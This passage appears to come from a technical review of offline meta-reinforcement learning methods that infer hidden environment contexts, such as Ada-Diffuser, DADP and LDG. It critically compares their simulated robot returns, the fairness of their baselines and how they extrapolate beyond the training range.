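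| Hidden factor | Diffuser | Diffusion Forcing | With DynaMITE module | With LILAC module | MetaDiffuser | Ada-Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, wind changes between episodes | −120.4 | −105.8 | −82.3 | −91.5 | −95.3 | −68.9 |
| Cheetah, wind changes every step | −148.5 | −102.0 | −87.2 | −96.7 | −105.6 | −73.5 |
| Cheetah, target speed | −102.4 | −85.6 | −60.2 | −67.8 | −62.6 | −45.8 |
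| Ant, direction | 188.6 | 195.4 | 266.7 | 233.6 | 229.4 | 285.3 |

Ada-Diffuser leads in every row, but some leads are more certain than others. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across seeds, its 32-point lead over MetaDiffuser in a wind that changes at every step is about four times the standard error of the difference. Its 19-point lead over Diffusion Forcing with DynaMITE's module on the ant is only slightly more than one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

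The paper also labels its results inconsistently. The appendix lists the main comparison's MetaDiffuser scores under "Diffuser + LILAC" and gives MetaDiffuser different scores, such as 245.9 on the ant and −106.8 in the changing wind. Ada-Diffuser scores best under either labelling.

The appendix also compares Ada-Diffuser with versions that receive the true context. The comparison covers the planner and two kinds of policy that generate only actions: Diffusion Policy, which generates several actions at a time, and IDQL, which combines a diffusion model with implicit Q-learning and chooses one action at a time. Each cell gives the return with the inferred context, then with the true one.

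| Hidden factor | Planner | Diffusion Policy | IDQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, wind changes between episodes | −68.9 / −57.8 | −58.5 / −52.0 | −48.5 / −41.6 |
| Cheetah, wind changes every step | −73.5 / −58.1 | −52.9 / −42.3 | −48.0 / −44.7 |
| Cheetah, direction | 943.3 / 962.1 | 960.7 / 972.4 | 965.0 / 969.8 |
| Cheetah, target speed | −45.8 / −38.3 | −41.0 / −39.8 | −38.6 / −33.8 |
| Ant, direction | 285.3 / 300.7 | 290.4 / 312.5 | 295.8 / 309.6 |

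The true context gave a higher average in all 15 pairs, as expected, but each oracle is a reference only for its own architecture. In the wind that changes at every step, the planner given the true wind scored −58.1, while the IDQL version that had to infer the wind scored −48.0. Changing how the agent generated actions therefore improved the score more than giving the planner the true wind did.

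Papers sometimes report how much of the gap between a blind policy and an oracle a method closes. That share depends heavily on the baseline. For the planner in the changing wind, Ada-Diffuser closes 83% of the gap measured from Diffuser and 65% measured from Diffusion Forcing. The second figure is more informative because Ada-Diffuser without its latents scored −103.5, almost the same as Diffusion Forcing.

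Small design choices also matter on this scale. Feng and colleagues' returns on the cheetah ranged from −70.4 to −63.6 across three noise schedules. That 6.8-point spread is more than half of the planner's 11-point gap to its oracle when the wind changes between episodes.

The paper also reports a meta-learned version of the planner, which scored 296.4 on the ant and −39.2 on the target-speed test. Both scores fall between those of the standard version and the oracle, and the second is close to the oracle's. The paper introduces the oracle and meta-learned versions together as using true latents, so the meta-learned version may also have had privileged information.

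Some of Ada-Diffuser's gains appear on tasks that were not designed to have a hidden context. In the smallest of three simulated mazes it scored 148.6, against 134.2 for the best rival, and on a set of long robot-arm tasks it succeeded 62.6% of the time, against 50.5% for the same policy without latents. On the other two mazes it was roughly level with Diffusion Forcing. A flexible latent can therefore improve a generative model for reasons unrelated to a changing environment. An ablation within the same test, like the one above, is thus better evidence of adaptation than a lead over rivals.

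### DADP and experts trained on each task

Wang and colleagues instead compared the methods with the experts that recorded the logs, one for each of a robot's 25 training settings. Each expert supplied 100 episodes (300 for the walker). They tested every method on the training settings, on five new settings within the training range and on five outside it. They averaged results over five seeds and reported the final checkpoint rather than the best one. Every agent had to gather its context while acting.

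Each cell lists returns for training settings, new in-range settings and out-of-range settings, in that order. The expert's return is its average on the training settings.

| Robot | Expert | CORRO | Prompt-DT | Meta-DT | DADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4575 | −301 / −246 / −293 | 1640 / 250 / 733 | 3857 / 3174 / 2776 | 3978 / 3001 / 3371 |
| Walker | 7101 | 61 / 66 / 9 | 590 / 435 / 427 | 1304 / 889 / 954 | 3999 / 2834 / 2197 |
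| Ant | 3598 | −867 / −962 / −1177 | 700 / 208 / 353 | 3045 / 3187 / 1498 | 3052 / 3485 / 1903 |
| Hopper | 1555 | 80 / 61 / 67 | 935 / 1148 / 1048 | 1140 / 1208 / 1070 | 1631 / 1686 / 1271 |

DADP has the highest score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is the half-cheetah with new in-range settings, where Meta-DT leads by 3,174 to 3,001, a gap smaller than DADP's standard deviation of 225 across seeds. DADP and Meta-DT are also practically tied on the ant's training settings.

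On the walker, DADP reaches 56% of the expert's return on settings from its own training data, and Meta-DT reaches 18%. On the half-cheetah and the ant, DADP reaches about 85% or more. The difference may be partly because the walker can fall over, and also because the experts score much higher on the walker than on the other robots and a single policy has to reproduce 25 different fast gaits.

DADP scores above the expert on the hopper, but it may not have improved on its teachers. Wang and colleagues limited episodes in the hopper's expert data to 500 steps, while they list a 1,000-step limit for testing all four robots. If the expert's return comes from the shorter episodes, the two scores are not comparable.

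The researchers trained no experts on the new settings of these four robots, so those settings have no expert scores. DADP scored higher on the ant's new in-range settings (3,485) than on its training settings (3,052), and higher on the half-cheetah outside the training range (3,371) than inside it (3,001). Some draws of five settings are probably easier than others. Without an expert's score for each new setting, a reader cannot tell whether a high score comes from good adaptation or an easy setting.

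Results were less clear for a simulated hand with shortened fingers, which had to open a door or move an object. There were only two training settings and one new one. On the door task, Prompt-DT scored 2,116 in the training settings, compared with 1,428 for DADP. In the new setting, DADP led with 1,494, followed by Meta-DT with 1,294 and Prompt-DT with 1,080, all less than half of the expert's 3,261. On the object task, DADP and Meta-DT were almost level in the new setting, at −5.74 and −5.77, and the expert scored −1.70.

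Wang and colleagues also changed the walker's friction during the episode, although DADP's encoder had trained on constant dynamics. The return was 4,100 with constant settings, between 4,105 and 4,348 when friction rose, fell or took a random value every 50 steps, and 3,772 when it jumped between two extremes. The encoder may have tracked these changes well, but the test did not include a blind policy, one that ignores the friction, for comparison. Such a policy might have done about as well, since the researchers remark that changes in friction or gravity tend to have little effect on the best gait.

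### How fair the comparisons are

Feng and colleagues rebuilt DynaMITE-RL and LILAC as modules with the same encoder network as Ada-Diffuser. This removes differences in network size, but also parts of the original methods. Neither module has its own network for the learned prior. The LILAC module reads the whole history, while the DynaMITE module infers the next latent from only the latest measurement. Their description of the DynaMITE module mentions no session endings or consistency loss, and the original DynaMITE-RL did much worse in its own tests without that loss. In the push example, one state and action contain no reading of the push, which also requires the next state. A module with only that state and action could infer the push only if the logged actions revealed it.

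Feng and colleagues also used some knowledge of the tests to set up Ada-Diffuser. When the wind changed between episodes, the encoder used data from several consecutive episodes. When the reward changed periodically, they timed the latent's updates to match the frequency of the changes. They describe no such adjustment for the baselines.

The MetaDiffuser scores should also be read with caution because Feng and colleagues presumably tested a reimplementation. MetaDiffuser's code is not public, which is why Wang and colleagues decided against a direct comparison with it. The method also assumes that the context stays fixed within a task, which is not true when the wind changes at every step.

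The DADP comparison mostly uses the competing methods' official code, which is more faithful but leaves the networks unequal. DADP generates actions with a diffusion transformer, whereas Prompt-DT and Meta-DT are Decision Transformers, and this difference can account for a large lead. In DADP's ablation, the diffusion policy without a latent scored 2,852 on the walker's new settings. In the main comparison, DADP scored 2,834 on those settings and Meta-DT scored 889. DADP's lead over Meta-DT on this robot is therefore poor evidence that the latent helps.

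The type of log also affects how the methods compare. All the data for the four robots came from near-optimal experts, and CORRO had already failed on expert logs in the tests by Li and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues found that CORRO did better than FOCAL on logs that included early exploration. CORRO's collapse in the DADP comparison may reflect its difficulty with narrow logs more than the general quality of its latent.

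Prompt-DT normally receives a demonstration from the new task. Wang and colleagues replaced the demonstration with the agent's own recent history so that every method started without help. This is reasonable when no data from the new environment is available before deployment, but the scores do not measure how well Prompt-DT performs as designed. For DADP, the source of the context mattered little. Its average return on new settings, as a fraction of the expert's return on the training settings, was 0.80 with context gathered while acting, 0.81 with a fixed clip from one of its own earlier episodes, and 0.78 when it started with such a clip and then switched to recent history.

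In each of these papers, the researchers found their own method best overall, but they had more reason to tune it carefully than to tune its rivals. Reruns by other groups can give a different ranking. CSRO beat FOCAL in tests by Gao and colleagues, but lost its advantage when Qian and colleagues reran both on their own data.

All the returns in this section come from simulators. In Feng and colleagues' work, the data closest to real logs were demonstrations by people controlling a robot arm remotely. Their planner learned partly from demonstrations without recorded actions, and it succeeded in 54% to 85% of attempts on three tasks, compared with 47% to 78% for an existing latent planner. The tasks were not designed to include a hidden context, so they test the generative model more than its ability to adapt.

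### Contexts outside the training range

Exact inference can cope surprisingly well with a context far outside the training range. Suppose the agent in the push example expects pushes with mean 0 and variance 4, and the true push is c = 10, five standard deviations from the mean. Its estimate after n readings is 4(y₁ + … + yₙ)/(4n + 1), which on average falls short of c by c/(4n + 1). Adding the variance of the estimate and the fresh noise gives an expected cost of

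1 + (c² + 16n)/(4n + 1)².

| Transitions seen | Cost with exact inference, c = 10 | Cost the agent's own belief implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.24 |

A blind policy has a cost of 101 at every step. The agent that infers the push removes about 94% of that cost after one transition, even though its prior gave such a push almost no probability. But its belief is badly overconfident. At that point the belief implies a squared error of 0.8 in its estimate of the push, while the actual squared error averages 4.6. An agent that used this belief to decide whether to explore further would stop too early.

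The estimate extrapolates because the formula from Bayes' rule is linear in the readings and holds for any c. A learned encoder isn't guaranteed to extrapolate. Suppose the training pushes lay between −2 and 2 and the network's estimate levels off at 2. With c = 10, the agent leaves a push of 8 uncancelled, so the cost is 1 + 8² = 65 however many transitions it reads. Squashing the latent's coordinates to a fixed range, which helped in the in-range tests by Nakhaei and colleagues, might make this failure more likely. The policy can also fail when the estimate is right, because the log contains no action that cancels a push of 10.

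The published tests are much milder. In the DADP comparison, the out-of-range leg lengths, torso lengths and damping values fall outside the training range by at most about a quarter of its width. For training pushes between −2 and 2, the equivalent would be a push of 3. The walker's case is unclear because Wang and colleagues list two training ranges for its friction. If the wider one is right, the test values exceed it by only 0.05, less than 4% of its width.

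Even these modest steps lowered DADP's return from 3,485 to 1,903 on the ant, from 2,834 to 2,197 on the walker and from 1,686 to 1,271 on the hopper. Meta-DT lost about half of its return on the ant. DORA was also tested just outside its training range, and its scores fell in most environments.

An agent that can train in the changed environment needs to extrapolate less. Chen, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *DADIFF*. Their agent has limited access to the new environment during training, so the method is neither offline nor zero-shot.

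### Does the shape of the latent space help?

If an encoder places similar dynamics close together, the latent for an unfamiliar environment is more likely to fall near one the policy can handle. Xu and colleagues built LDG (Latent Dynamics Geometries) on this idea. Its encoder reads a window of recent states and actions, and windows of 50 steps worked best. Training combines an ELBO for predicting the next state, the reinforcement learning loss, and an InfoNCE loss that treats windows with the same physical parameters as matching. Like the offline contrastive methods, LDG therefore requires knowing which windows share a context, but not the parameter values.

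Their theorem bounds the agent's regret in a new environment. The bound rises with two properties of the encoder, the spread of its latents within one environment and a constant L_E. L_E is the largest ratio, over pairs of environments, of the distance between their average latents to the total variation distance between their distributions of context windows. Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. A small L_E means that environments with similar context windows have similar average latents.

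The theorem is only a loose guide to what makes a good latent space. An encoder that gives every window the same latent is useless, yet it has no scatter and an L_E of zero. The bound accounts for the resulting loss in a separate term for training error, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness alone allows this collapse.

Over long windows, total variation also barely distinguishes small changes from large ones. In the push example, the total variation between windows of 50 readings is above 0.999 whether the pushes differ by 1 or by 3. When environments are this easy to tell apart, a small L_E limits how far apart the latents can lie but does not order them by how much the environments differ. In a simulator without noise, even a tiny change in mass usually makes the old transitions impossible, so the proof's requirement that different environments share some windows generally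 fails.

The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues scaled one physical property at a time by a multiplier, and only ×1 was within the training range. The returns below are averages over five seeds, listed in the order of the multipliers.

| Robot and multipliers | Blind policy | RMA, true parameters | RMA, inferred | LDG without contrastive loss | LDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass ×0.5, ×1, ×2 | 778 / 3011 / 809 | 625 / 2545 / 2747 | 3092 / 3102 / 563 | 2810 / 2893 / 711 | 3154 / 3434 / 1349 |
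| Half-cheetah, mass ×0.5, ×1, ×2 | 5375 / 5753 / 3705 | 6542 / 9589 / 5676 | 7123 / 9281 / 5615 | 6421 / 6466 / 4566 | 5999 / 8022 / 5284 |
| Walker, damping ×0.3, ×1, ×2.2 | 4734 / 4696 / 4651 | 3667 / 3389 / 4237 | 4117 / 4139 / 4096 | 4733 / 4749 / 4708 | 5342 / 5320 / 5349 |
| Ant, damping ×0.3, ×1, ×2.2 | 3443 / 3909 / 4228 | 2011 / 3182 / 3122 | 1567 / 1033 / 666 | 3629 / 2062 / 3602 | 4797 / 4804 / 4789 |

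The hopper is the most informative row, because the blind policy loses about three quarters of its return when the mass halves or doubles. LDG stays near its normal score at half the mass but falls to 1,349 at double. The policy given the true parameters scores 625 at half the mass and 2,747 at double. A true parameter outside the training range is still an unfamiliar input, so the network's response to it is hard to predict.

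On the walker, the blind policy's return changes by less than 2% across the damping values. LDG's lead there is the same size at ×1 as at the extremes, so it comes from a better policy overall rather than better extrapolation.

The best-controlled comparison is between LDG and a version of it without the contrastive loss. The full method had the higher return in 18 of 20 tests, which also included parameters that shifted slightly every 200 steps and a motor that failed mid-episode. With the small shifts, LDG's return barely changed on the walker but fell from 4,804 to 3,462 on the ant. With a motor failure, its return was only 596 on the hopper and 952 on the walker, though the other methods scored lower.

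To test whether smoothness was the reason, Xu and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights so that the encoder cannot amplify small changes in its input. On the ant, this gave a better return within the training range (5,538 against 5,184) but a much worse one at 2.2 times the usual damping (2,612 against 4,789). On the walker, the contrastive loss was better in every test. Xu and colleagues conclude that a latent space needs structure as well as smoothness. The results support this, but spectral normalisation limits the encoder's response to changes in its input rather than L_E itself, so the two methods enforce different kinds of smoothness.

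LDG did worse than RMA on the half-cheetah in most tests. Plots of its latents showed little overlap between environments with different parameters, which leaves few shared windows to connect them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smoothness constraint also dampens the abrupt forces that a fast gait needs.

The learned space sometimes represented properties that never varied in training. An encoder trained with varying mass and fixed damping still arranged unfamiliar damping values in order, presumably because both make the robot harder to move. In the push example, if a faulty motor adds a constant b to every action, then s′ = s + a + c + b, and a policy needs only the sum c + b. An encoder trained on varying pushes would infer that sum without any examples of faulty motors, as long as the sum stayed within the range of pushes it had seen. Xu and colleagues found a similar limit. When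 the new property had a much stronger effect than those that varied in training, the learned space was too compressed to represent it.
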